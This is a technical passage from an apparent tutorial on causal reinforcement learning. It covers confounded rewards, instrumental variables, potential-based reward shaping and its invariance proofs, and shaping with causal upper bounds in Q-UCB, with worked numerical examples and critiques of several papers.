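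Even a valid instrument may estimate a different quantity from the one the learner needs. In the two-action example, suppose a supervisor flips a coin in each round and, on heads, tells the actor to take action 1. The actor obeys 20% of the time, whatever U is. On heads, the share of action 1 rises from 50% to 60% and the average reward falls from 0.75 to 0.70, so the formula gives −0.05/0.10 = −0.5 for action 1 compared with action 0, while the true average difference is −0.1. If the supervisor instead asks for action 0, the share of action 1 falls to 40% and the average reward falls to 0.72, so the formula gives +0.3.

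Both instruments are valid, but each measures the effect only in the rounds where it changed the action. A request for action 1 can change the action only when the actor would otherwise have taken action 0, which mostly happens when U = 0, while requests for action 0 mostly change the action when U = 1. To use the formula for a policy that applies to everyone, a learner has to assume that the action has the same effect at every value of U, or that the instrument changes the action equally often at every value.

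Shao treats instruments and proxies as versions of one mathematical problem. In both, the learner looks for a function whose prediction errors average to zero at every value of another variable, Z for instruments and V for proxies. One algorithm can therefore handle both, and Shao's thesis tests such an algorithm on each.

### When the bias feeds on itself

Correcting the reward is more urgent when a learner's advice affects the next set of records. Suppose a patient's chance of recovery on a drug is one minus a frailty score, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If all patients took the drug, 50% would recover. Doctors start by giving it to the frailer half, so the records show a recovery rate of 25%.

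A learner trained on these records recommends against the drug. Doctors then reserve it for the frailest 20%, and its recorded recovery rate falls to 10%. After the learner is retrained, they give the drug only to the frailest 5%, and the rate falls to 2.5%. Each update appears to confirm the one before, although the drug hasn't changed.

The bias formula explains why. The difference between patients who received the drug and those who didn't stays at −0.5, but the share who didn't receive it rises from 50% to 80% and then 95%, so the bias grows from −0.25 to −0.40 and then −0.475. The assumption-free bounds widen at the same rate. Measuring frailty may not help by this stage, because hardly any robust patients still receive the drug. Assigning the drug at random to a few patients in every round would stop the cycle.

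Feedback can also shrink the bias, as it would have if the learner had recommended the drug and doctors had given it to more patients.

### Justifying Λ or an instrument

No amount of confounded data can determine Λ, so analysts often compare the hidden variable with recorded ones. Bruns-Smith and Zhou describe the usual procedure:

1. Estimate the propensity of each action from all recorded variables.
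2. Leave out one variable, such as smoking status, and estimate the propensities again.
3. Compute the ratio between the two sets of odds, which shows how strongly that variable influences the action.
4. Repeat for the other variables, and set Λ to the largest ratio or to a high percentile of the ratios.

If smoking is the strongest recorded influence on a treatment and has a ratio of 3, an analyst might choose Λ = 3, reasoning that no unrecorded variable is likely to matter more.

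This argument is most convincing when the records already contain everything that the decision makers were supposed to consider. It is weak when experts rely on unrecorded impressions, since the strongest influence may then be missing from the data. The limit also has to hold for every value of the hidden variable, so one rare condition that rules out a treatment can invalidate a Λ that describes most patients well. The two-action example has no recorded variables to compare with, so the procedure can't be used there.

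Researchers don't have to defend an exact value of Λ if they report the value at which their conclusion changes. If a new policy outperforms current practice up to Λ = 10, critics need to name an unrecorded influence that changes the odds of treatment more than tenfold. If the advantage disappears at Λ = 1.2, an ordinary unrecorded factor could explain it.

The fresh-draw assumption needs separate justification, which the Markov test described earlier can provide. Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the hidden variable has no memory if and only if the recorded states and actions satisfy the Markov assumption. If the data fail the test, adding past steps to the state may let them pass, but it also makes Λ harder to interpret, because the comparison with recorded variables then involves whole histories. When the hidden variable is a lasting trait, Bruns-Smith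 and Zhou recommend collecting better measurements or using a partially observable model.

The records can show whether an instrument changes the action, but they generally can't prove that it affects the reward only through the action. That claim has to come from knowledge of how the instrument works. For example, the doctor who happens to be on duty may influence which drug a patient receives, but a doctor who prescribes differently may also monitor patients differently. A randomised reminder to consider a drug is easier to defend because chance determines who sees it and its designers can make sure that it changes nothing else about the patient's care.

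## Reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Learning to ride a bicycle to a distant goal is slow if the only reward comes on arrival. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) therefore gave their simulated cyclist an extra reward for riding towards the goal. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned the extra reward while riding towards the goal and received no penalty while riding away.

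Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a few states. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and a step forward earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, a learner that goes back and forth for long enough collects more than it would by going to the goal. If a step back also subtracts an extra 3, the bonus and the penalty cancel, and the round trip loses 2, as it would without them.

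### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this cancellation into a general rule. A potential function Φ assigns a number to each state, for instance an estimate of how promising the state is. Potential-based shaping adds the following term to each reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The shaped reward is the original reward plus the discounted potential of the state the learner enters, minus the potential of the state it leaves. Ng and colleagues prove that the shaped and original rewards have the same best policies.

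We can prove this by adding up the shaping terms along a trajectory. For three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After N steps, the total is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the process continues forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the process ends, we set the potential of the last state to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the learner can't influence it because the starting state comes before the first action.

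The same sum gives the shaped values:

Q′(s, x) = Q(s, x) − Φ(s)

All actions in a state lose the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen points out that this equation holds for every policy, not only the best one. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best shaped value therefore also falls 0.1 short of the best original value.

A numerical example has three states, A, B and E, with γ = 0.9. The learner starts in A, and the episode ends in E. From A, the learner can go to E for a reward of 5 or to B for no reward. From B, it can go to E for a reward of 10 or back to A for no reward. The potentials are 2 for A, 8 for B and 0 for E.

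| Path | Original return | Total shaping | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, E | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| A, B, E | 9 | 5.2 − 7.2 = −2 | 7 |
| A, B, A, B, E | 7.29 | 5.2 − 5.58 + 4.212 − 5.832 = −2 | 5.29 |

Shaping lowers the return of each path by exactly 2, the potential of A. This holds even if we give B an absurd potential, such as −50. Shaping then subtracts 52 on the move from A to B and adds 50 on the move from B to E, so the path through B still has a shaped return of 7.

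A bonus of 6 for every move from A to B, with no penalty for going back, fails in the same way as the bicycle reward. The path A, B, E is now worth 15, but moving between A and B forever is worth 6/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 31.6.

### Hidden variables do not break the cancellation

The sum above depends only on the sequence of states, not on how likely the sequence was, whether the process satisfies the Markov assumption, or whether a hidden variable influenced the rewards. For a given distribution of starting states, shaping lowers every policy's average return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same within any class, such as policies that see only part of the state.

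Li and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping preserves the best policies in the confounded Markov decision process when the number of steps is fixed and the last potential is zero. In the shop from the first section, shaping does not change the ranking among policies that see only the stock, or among policies that also use the manager's intention.

### Why the rule needs this form

Conversely, Ng and colleagues prove that if a shaping rule can't be written as a difference of potentials, it makes a suboptimal policy look best in some environment.

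We can see why by comparing two routes to an end state e, after which there is no more shaping. One goes from s₁ directly to e, and the other goes through s₂. They receive the same total shaping if

F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, e) = F(s₁, e)

If this equation holds for every pair of states, we can define Φ(s) as −F(s, e), and the rule is potential-based. Otherwise, for some pair of states, one route receives more shaping than the other by some amount d. We can then design an environment where the learner must choose between these two routes and the one with less shaping earns d/2 more true reward. With shaping added, the worse route has the higher total reward by d/2.

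The converse applies to rules that must be safe in every environment. In a particular environment, other bonuses can be harmless. In the three-state example, going straight from A to E is worth 5 and going through B is worth 9, so any bonus below 4 for the direct route leaves the best policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the best policies of a given task. However, a designer must know the gap of 4 between the two routes to use it, and a learner usually has to discover such gaps.

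### Conditions that are easy to miss

The potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Entering the first earns 100 + 10γ and entering the second earns 1,000γ, so the second earns more whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, even though its original reward is 0.

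A single end state can cause the same problem. If we give E a potential of 50 in the three-state example, the direct path gains 0.9 × 50 = 45 and the path through B gains 0.81 × 50 = 40.5. The direct path now looks better by 0.5.

Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping term on the last step, but this only moves the problem back one step, because the potential of the state before the end is then never subtracted from the learner's reward. When a program stops every episode after a fixed number of steps, the state where it stops also counts as an end state and needs a potential of zero in that episode, even if it has its usual potential in other episodes.

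The discount factor in the shaping term must also match the learner's own, or the potentials in the middle don't cancel.

If the potentials change during learning, their time indices have to match. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, use

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time when the learner arrived in s and t′ is the time when it arrived in s′. The learner pays for leaving a state at the same potential it received for entering, so the sum cancels as before. Some researchers had thought that a learner couldn't settle on a policy until the potentials stopped changing. Devlin and Kudenko prove otherwise, and their demonstrations use random potentials that never settle.

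Using the newest potential for both states breaks the cancellation. Suppose that in every episode the potential of B rises from 8 to 13 while the learner is there. The learner receives credit for 8 on arrival and loses 13 on departure, which lowers its return by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The path through B then looks 0.5 worse than the direct path, although it is really 4 better.

The formula in Li and colleagues' proposition has a related problem, probably a slip in notation. It applies the current step's potential function to both the current and next states. If the functions differ between steps, then over two steps with a final potential of zero, the second state's potential remains in the sum of shaping terms, and that potential depends on the first action. The proposition holds if the next step's function is applied to the next state and the potential after the last step is zero.

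In another paper from 2003, Wiewiora and co-authors extended the rule to potentials that depend on the action, with F = γΦ(s′, x′) − Φ(s, x), where x′ is the next action. After cancellation, −Φ(s, x) now remains, and it differs between actions. The learner must therefore add the potential back by choosing the action with the highest Q′(s, x) + Φ(s, x). Suppose that in state A the potential is 6 for moving to B and 1 for going to E. The shaped values are then 9 − 6 = 3 and 5 − 1 = 4, which wrongly rank E above B. Adding 6 and 1 back restores the correct order.

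In 2015, Harutyunyan and co-authors proposed learning an action-dependent potential from arbitrary advice while the learner trains. They argued that the learner could skip the correction if the potential started at zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) shows that this is false, because the term to add back is the current potential, which doesn't stay at zero. Without the correction, bad advice can change the policy the learner ends up with. The original tests didn't reveal the flaw because they used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues also tried a corrected version, but good advice then no longer sped up learning. They recommend instead policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which lets the advice influence the choice of actions early on and gradually reduces that influence to zero.

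### Potentials as starting guesses

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. Q-learning uses the same target as a DQN, y + γ max Q(s′, x′), but keeps its estimates in a table. One agent receives shaping rewards. The other receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to each of its estimates for state s. If both go through the same experiences, they make the same updates.

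In the three-state example, suppose the shaped learner starts with every estimate at zero. When it first moves from A to B, its error is the shaping reward, 0.9 × 8 − 2 = 5.2. The other learner starts with estimates of 2 in A and 8 in B, so its error for the same step is 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 2, also 5.2. The errors also match at every later step, so the two sets of estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. The learners therefore choose actions with the same probabilities under any rule that depends only on differences between estimates. Most common rules do, such as taking the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one otherwise.

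For a learner that stores its values in a table, Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values directly, which is simpler than adding shaping rewards. With continuous states, it may be hard to start the value function at a chosen shape, so shaping can still be useful. Devlin and Kudenko show that shaping is no longer equivalent to setting starting values when potentials change over time, because a starting value can't reflect later changes.

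The best starting guess is the right answer. If Φ equals V∗, the best shaped value is zero in every state. In the example, V∗ is 9 in A and 10 in B, so the four possible moves have these shaped rewards:

| Move | Shaped reward |
|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| A to E | 5 − 9 = −4 |
| B to E | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| B to A | 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9 |

With V∗ as the potential, the learner can find the best policy from immediate rewards alone. V∗ is unknown before training, but an estimate can help. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time, and otherwise in a random one. They estimated V∗ as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Using either this estimate or half of it as the potential sped up learning.

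A bad potential slows learning. Suppose the learner in the three-state example moves its estimates halfway towards the target after each step and always continues from B to E. Without shaping, it has to try the path through B four times before that path is sure to look better than the direct one. A potential of 8 for B reduces this to two tries, and a potential of −50 raises it to seven.

The potential also affects how often the learner tries the path, so the number of tries understates the harm. With −50, moving to B looks worse than the other action after the first attempt, and a learner that always takes the best-looking action never tries it again. If the learner picks one of the two actions at random 10% of the time, it goes to B on about one in twenty visits to A, so seven tries take about 140 episodes.

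For this reason, potentials that are too high are usually safer than potentials that are too low. Wiewiora cites results for deterministic goal-finding tasks, where the time to find the goal grows at most polynomially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are too high, but can grow exponentially if they are too low. High starting values help because whenever an action turns out worse than expected, the learner moves on to something it hasn't tried. Similarly, Grześ says that Φ(s) should be at least V∗(s) in every state for algorithms that rely on optimism to explore.

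When several agents learn at once, a difference in exploration can have lasting effects. Devlin and Kudenko show that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. However, shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach.

### Safer exploration bonuses

Many learners receive a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, but this bonus generally isn't a difference of potentials. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies such bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. A learner may never score without a bonus, but the bonus may also lead it to take pointless risks because dangerous situations stay unfamiliar.

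One method preserves the best policy by adding bonuses during an episode and subtracting them all on the last step. Because of discounting, the amount subtracted has to grow with the length of the episode. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first of 1,000 steps means subtracting about 23,000 on the last. In Montezuma's Revenge, a learner using this method never scored. A version that subtracted each bonus one step later did better, but still worse than the uncorrected bonus. PIES performed well at first, but its performance fell as the bonus approached zero, halfway through training.

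The new method, ADOPS, estimates the value of each action twice, once for the game's rewards and once for the bonuses. It then adjusts the bonus only where necessary:

- If an action is worse than the current policy by the game's rewards alone, but the bonus would make it look at least as good, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action looks slightly worse.
- If an action is at least as good by the game's rewards, but the bonuses would make it look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus until the action breaks even.

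In the three-state example, with exact values, the method would allow a bonus of 3 for going straight from A to E but would reduce a bonus of 10 to just under 4. It doesn't contradict the converse theorem, because its bonuses depend on the values of the particular environment.

Every version of ADOPS scored higher than the three older correction methods. The best version, which introduced the adjustments gradually as the value estimates improved, also beat the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each). This is fairly weak evidence from a single game. The guarantee for ADOPS is also weaker than the one for potential-based shaping, which preserves the best policy for any Φ. ADOPS needs accurate value estimates and a learner that never settles on a policy that changing one action would clearly improve. If it took its value estimates from confounded records, it would protect the wrong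 actions.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews methods that change the reward during training. The standard guarantees apply only when the method adds something to the task's reward. If it replaces that reward with a learned or generated one, the guarantees don't carry over unless someone establishes an explicit link between the two rewards. Bahrpeyma also finds little theory on how changing bonuses interact with neural networks and replay, in which a learner trains repeatedly on stored steps. The learner may combine stored steps whose shaping rewards come from an old potential with steps that use a newer one.

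### Shaping a confounded reward

The proof does not require the original reward to be correct, so shaping preserves whichever policy is best under that reward, even if the reward is wrong.

The two-action game has a single state, so any potential affects both actions equally. Suppose a learner repeats the game with γ = 0.9 and sets the potential to 9, the value the records suggest for always taking action 1. The shaping term is then 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 in every round.

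| Reward per round | Action 1 | Action 0 | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.5 | 0.6 | Action 0 |
| True, with shaping | −0.4 | −0.3 | Action 0 |
| Recorded | 0.9 | 0.6 | Action 1 |
| Recorded, with shaping | 0.0 | −0.3 | Action 1 |

A learner that plays the game itself and adds this potential still finds that action 0 is better, even though the potential comes from a biased estimate. A learner that adds it to the recorded rewards still prefers action 1, and would do so even with a perfect potential. The same is true with more states, although the potential then affects individual rewards differently. The observed rewards and transitions define their own decision process, and by the theorem, shaping preserves the best policy of that process. This also applies when only the transitions are confounded, as in the windy gridworld.

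A biased potential can mislead an online learner for a while. In the hallway example, Li and colleagues calculate the shaping reward the robot gets for regaining its balance at the start of the hallway. The reward is a bonus of 0.5 when the potentials are the true values, zero when they come from the competent demonstrator's records, and a penalty of 19 when they come from the incompetent demonstrator's records. Li and colleagues warn that potentials taken from these records can lead to suboptimal performance. That is a real danger if training stops early or the robot stops exploring, but the penalty doesn't change which policy is best. In Q-learning with a table, the estimates still converge to the right values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its step sizes at a suitable rate.

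Using confounded records as a potential is therefore much safer than mixing them with the learner's own trials, the approach that did worst in the earlier bandit experiments. A potential acts only as a starting guess. If each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target, the starting value's weight falls to about 0.5% after 50 updates.

Rescaling doesn't repair a confounded reward either. Ng and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant also preserves the best policy. Multiplying the recorded averages by ten gives 9 and 6, so action 1 still looks better. But when episodes vary in length, adding a positive constant favors longer episodes. If we add 10 to every reward in the three-state example, moving between A and B forever earns 100, while the path A, B, E earns 28.

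An arbitrary bonus can change which action looks best, so it can correct a confounded reward. Subtracting 0.4 from the recorded rewards of action 1 gives the true averages, 0.5 and 0.6. But choosing 0.4 requires knowing the bias, which can't be determined from the records. In the model where the actor flips a coin, the same records are unbiased, and subtracting 0.4 would make the learner choose the worse action.

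A correction that fixes the choice in this example must treat the two actions differently, so it can't be a difference of state potentials. An action-dependent potential doesn't help, because the learner must add it back before choosing. Adjustment, instruments and proxies can change the best policy because they add information or assumptions from outside the confounded records, and if those are wrong, more data won't correct the result. A learner that can act in the environment can use the records more safely by taking its rewards from its own trials and using the records only for the potential. For example, it can use them to compute a causal upper bound on V∗, which provides the optimism needed for exploration.

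## Shaping rewards with causal upper bounds

Li and colleagues (ICML 2025) use a causal upper bound on V∗ as the reward-shaping potential for an online learner.

### From records to a potential

The method deals with episodes of H steps and no discount. For each data set, it starts after the last step, where every value is zero, and works backwards. At step h, it computes a bound for every action x that the demonstrator took in state s:

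Q_up(s, x) = p · [E[Y | s, x] + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, x) V_up(s′)] + (1 − p) · [b + min(max_s′ V_up(s′), (H − h)b)]

Here p is the propensity and b is the highest possible reward. The cap (H − h)b is the largest total reward possible in the remaining steps. The state's upper bound, V_up(s), is the largest Q_up(s, x) among the recorded actions.

With several data sets, the method keeps the smallest bound for each state. A state that appears in no data set gets the highest total reward still possible as its bound.

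The method's weak point is that it considers only recorded actions. In the exact equation, an action the demonstrator never took has a propensity of zero, so its bound is the maximum possible value, and one such action raises the whole state's bound to that value. Leaving these actions out gives more useful numbers, but they may no longer be upper bounds. Suppose a demonstrator in the two-action game always takes action 1. The method then computes a bound of 0.5 per round, although action 0 earns 0.6. Adding the original actor's records, which give a bound of 0.95, doesn't help because the method keeps the smaller number.

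The bound can also jump when one more action appears in the records. In a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, if the demonstrator always takes an action worth 0.8, the method's bound is 0.8. If the demonstrator takes another action once in every hundred rounds, that action's bound is at least 0.99, and so is the state's bound. A high potential can therefore mean that a state is valuable, or only that the records contain little data on one of its actions.

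Li and colleagues prove that the exact equation converges to a unique upper bound when the environment stays the same over time. Their proof assumes that every action has a positive propensity in every state, which excludes the cases above. An invalid bound can slow the learner down but can't change which policy is best.

### The walking robot

The hallway robot from the earlier section has ten squares to cross. When the robot is steady, a small step moves it forward and keeps it steady, while a big step leaves it in place and off balance. When it is off balance, a hidden coin flip determines which step size works. The right size moves the robot forward, steadies it and gives a reward of 1. The wrong size leaves it in place and off balance, and gives a reward of −1.

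The paper's printed rule also gives a full point for a small step when steady. Its table of values fits half a point instead, with a full point for reaching the goal, so we use those rewards here. A steady robot that takes only small steps then earns 9 × 0.5 + 1 = 5.5. An off-balance robot that can't see the coin flip guesses right half of the time. It then stands steady one square ahead, where its value is 5.0. After a wrong guess it is back where it started, so

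V = ½(1 + 5.0) + ½(−1 + V)

which gives V = 5.0. Under the printed rule, the steady value would be 10, which is higher than the paper's own upper bound.

| Source of the potential | Off balance | Steady | Steady minus off balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True best values | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Naive estimate, competent demonstrator | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Naive estimate, incompetent demonstrator | −23 | −42 | −19 |
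| Causal upper bound from both | 9.0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

The causal bounds are 4 points too high in both conditions, so the error cancels in the difference, and the robot gets the same bonus for regaining its balance as it would with the true values.

In this example, the competent demonstrator never takes a small step when steady. It always takes a big one, because it can see how to recover and earn a full point on the next step. But a small step is the best choice there for a robot that can't see the coin flip. The method ignores this untried action when it processes the demonstrator's records. Its result still exceeds the true value, because its overly optimistic estimates for the off-balance steps make up for the omission.

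The paper's appendix gives different bounds for the start of the hallway, 7.6 off balance and 9.3 steady. These bounds are also above the true values and higher when the robot is steady. However, for a steady robot these bounds stay at 9.3 for the first five positions and fall to 5.3 only on the last square before the goal, so they give no information about progress for half of the hallway.

They also make finishing look bad at first. The step from the last square to the goal has a shaped reward of 1 − 5.3 = −4.3, while a pointless big step on that square has a shaped reward of 0. The learner has to discover by trial and error that it loses the 5.3 no matter how the episode ends.

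### Q-UCB Shaping

For the online part, Li and colleagues modify Q-UCB, a version of Q-learning that Jin and co-authors published in 2018. Q-UCB adds a bonus to each update that shrinks as the learner repeats an action, so rarely tried actions look better than they otherwise would. The new version, Q-UCB Shaping, uses the potential in three places and changes the starting estimates:

| | Q-UCB | Q-UCB Shaping |
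|---|---|---|
| Starting estimates | H | 0 |
| Reward in the update | y | y + Φ_h+1(s′) − Φ_h(s) |
| Bonus on the t-th visit | c√(H³ι/t) | c√(HΦ_m²ι/t) |
| Cap on a state's value | H | Φ_h(s) |

Φ_m is the largest potential, c is a constant, and ι grows slowly with the size of the problem and the number of steps. In 20-step episodes with a largest potential of 10, the new bonus is half the old one. In each state, the learner takes the action with the highest estimate and then updates it:

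Q(s, x) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, x) + α · (shaped reward + V(s′) + bonus)

The step size α is (H + 1)/(H + t) on the t-th visit to a given state and action. On the first visit α equals 1, so the update replaces the starting estimate. The starting estimate therefore affects only whether the learner tries the action at all.

A starting estimate of zero works with an upper bound because shaping changes the best value of a state to V∗ − Φ, which is zero or less if Φ is at least V∗. Zero is therefore at least as high as the true shaped value of every action, so untried actions look attractive.

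In the three-state example from the previous section, going straight from A to E earns 5, going through B is worth 9, and γ is 0.9. Suppose the potentials are 10 for A and 12 for B, both above the true values of 9 and 10. If the learner first goes straight to E, its shaped reward is 5 − 10 = −5. The untried action still has an estimate of 0, so the learner tries it next. With a potential of 1 for both states, the same first step gives 5 − 1 = 4, so a learner without bonuses that always takes the action with the highest estimate would never try B.

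*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a 25-by-25 grid to examine the case where the potential is exactly V∗. The best actions then have a shaped reward of zero, and the shaped reward of every other action is negative. Learning is faster with initial estimates slightly below zero than at zero, because the estimate for a best action rises above the others as soon as the learner tries it, and the search in that state can stop. A learner with a loose causal bound can't set its initial estimates this way, since it doesn't know how far below zero the best shaped value lies.

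Wiewiora showed that shaping has the same effect as starting each estimate at Φ, a result Li and colleagues restate in their appendix. A version of Q-UCB that started at the causal bound, with suitably smaller bonuses and caps, might therefore learn just as fast without shaping rewards. The paper doesn't include this comparison, so its experiments can't separate the value of shaping from the value of knowing the bound.

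The algorithm's shaping term, shown in the table, cancels. The formula in the paper's proposition, Φ_h(s′) − Φ_h(s), does not cancel because of the indexing slip described in the previous section. If one state's potential falls from 9 to 8 between the learner's arrival and departure, and another's falls from 9 to 6, the formula leaves a bonus of 1 for visiting the first state and 3 for visiting the second. The January 2025 technical report by Li and colleagues has the same formula in its proposition. The experiments avoid the problem by using the same potential for a state at every step, although that potential must still drop to zero when an episode ends.

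### What the regret bound implies

Li and colleagues prove a limit on the total regret of Q-UCB Shaping, assuming that Φ lies between V∗ and H everywhere. They call this condition conservative optimism. Let Δ(s, x) be the smallest amount, over all steps, by which action x falls short of the best action in state s. With S states, A actions and T steps in total, the regret is at most of order

Σ H⁵ log(SAT)/Δ(s, x) + Σ H⁶ log(SAT)/Δ(s, x)

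The first sum covers the state-action pairs that the paper calls pseudo-suboptimal, and the second covers the rest. The known rate for ordinary Q-UCB is H⁶, so shaping improves the guarantee for pairs in the first sum by a factor of H, or 20 in a 20-step episode.

The improvement comes from a limit on how often the learner visits these pairs. The potential caps the value of the next state, which in turn caps the learner's estimate for an action. Once the bonuses have shrunk below Δ, the cap on this estimate is below the value of the best action, and the learner never takes the worse action again.

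The size of the first group matters. A pair belongs to it if, at some step h,

y − Φ_h(s) + 2E[Φ_h+1(s′)] + Δ(s, x) ≤ V∗_h(s)

The proof compares the right side with estimates of shaped values, so V∗ here has to mean the best value after shaping, which is the original V∗ minus Φ. The two Φ_h(s) terms then cancel, and the condition becomes

y + 2E[Φ_h+1(s′)] + Δ(s, x) ≤ original V∗_h(s)

The potential of the next state counts twice, so an action qualifies for the first group only if it leads to states with low potential. Stepping into lava early in an episode can qualify because the episode ends there and the potential is zero. An action that wastes a step usually can't, since most of the future reward is still available. The first group may therefore be small in many problems.

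Before the last simplification, the theorem's two rates are H³Φ_m² and H⁴Φ_m², where Φ_m is the largest potential. The paper then replaces Φ_m with its maximum, H. If Φ_m is only half of H, the unsimplified guarantee is better by a factor of four for every pair.

The theorem is informative only for runs much longer than the paper's lava experiments, which last 20,000 steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, no learner could accumulate more than 20,000 in regret over that time, while H⁵ is 3.2 million for H = 20. A better upper limit on regret also doesn't prove that the regret itself is lower.

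### Experiments in windy grids

The experiments use grids in which wind can push the agent off course. The reward is -0.1 for each step, +0.2 for each coin and -1 for touching lava. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, touches lava or hits the step limit. Three demonstrators supplied records for each grid. Most of the demonstrators could sense the wind, which the learner can't.

In two grids, called LavaCross, a north wind blows 80% or 70% of the time and pushes the agent south. A safe, L-shaped route follows the left and lower walls. One demonstrator instead used the northern side of the lava and moved only when the air was still, so that side looks safe in its records. A learner that goes there without sensing the wind soon ends up in the lava. A third lava grid is a maze with three coins, two of which can be collected safely only by an agent that senses the wind.

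The rival potentials were ordinary value estimates from the same records, using the lowest, highest or average estimate among the three demonstrators for each state. The experimenters also tested BCQ, an offline neural-network method that stays close to recorded actions, and shaping based on BCQ. The table gives the share of states in which each learner finally chose the best action.

| Method | Empty grid | LavaCross, easy | LavaCross, hard | Maze |
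|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-UCB without shaping | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Shaping, lowest estimate | 72% | 49% | 30% | 24% |
| Shaping, highest estimate | 73% | 52% | 59% | 33% |
| Shaping, average estimate | 74% | 50% | 49% | 24% |
| BCQ | 79% | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Shaping with BCQ | 88% | 31% | 22% | 3% |
| Shaping, causal bound | 76% | 70% | 81% | 90% |

Causal shaping gave no real advantage in the empty grid. Its regret roughly matched that of shaping with the ordinary estimates, and both BCQ methods found the best action in more states. With no lava, and with wind equally likely from each direction, an agent that can't feel the wind should simply head for the goal. The ordinary estimates already favour squares near the goal, so correcting them adds little.

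In the three lava grids, the causal bound did better than every alternative, and the gap was largest in the maze. We would expect this pattern if confounded potentials lead the learner towards routes that only the demonstrators could use safely. In another maze, with fewer coins, causal shaping was again the only version that converged quickly to the right policy.

The comparison with unshaped Q-UCB is much less informative. That algorithm assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and starts every estimate at H, which is 15 or 20 here. Most rewards in these grids are negative, so the learner spends the whole experiment correcting estimates far above the true values. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they expected the algorithm to do badly. A fairer baseline would start every estimate at zero and use no shaping. In a grid without coins, every reward is zero or negative, so zero is a valid upper bound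 and this baseline would be optimistic without any records.

The choice of demonstrators may also have helped. If the cautious demonstrator always takes the same action along the safe route, the method ignores the other actions there and computes nearly the true value of following that route, which is also the best route for the learner. With only an adventurous and a random demonstrator, the potential might have been much less useful. The regret results are averages over three random seeds, and all the grids are small enough to store the values in a table.

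### From tables to robots

In robotics, states and actions are continuous, so a learner can't store the bound in a table. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim take up this problem in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, which they presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents in 2026. They prove the upper bound for endless, discounted problems and then train a neural network to approximate it. Their implementation departs from the theory in several places:

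| Theory | Implementation | Cost to the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value over all actions | Average over the demonstrator's actions | The result can fall below V∗ |
| Propensities p and 1 − p | Densities of a fitted normal distribution at two actions | The weights need not add up to 1 |
| Best next state anywhere | Best nearby state, according to a model fitted to the records | It can miss outcomes that never appear in the records |
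| Highest possible reward | Highest recorded reward | It is too low if better rewards exist |
| Full potential | Potential multiplied by β, which is 0.1 or 0.001 | The scaled potential may lie below V∗ |
| Same discount for shaping and learning | 1 for shaping and 0.99 for learning | The potentials no longer cancel exactly |

Juliani and colleagues justify the first replacement by assuming that the demonstrator is competitive. If it isn't, the average over its actions may be far below the value of the best action.

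The second replacement, of a probability with a density, is necessary because any single action in a continuous range has probability zero. But a density can exceed 1. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its centre, and for three independent joints the density there is about 64. The convergence proof needs weights that add up to 1. With larger weights, repeated updates can raise the values indefinitely. The implementation therefore depends on a cap, the highest recorded reward divided by 1 − γ, which the researchers added to prevent overestimates.

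The third replacement has some merit because a robot can't jump to an arbitrary position. But the model learns from confounded records, so it can miss outcomes like the bottom-left corner in the windy gridworld.

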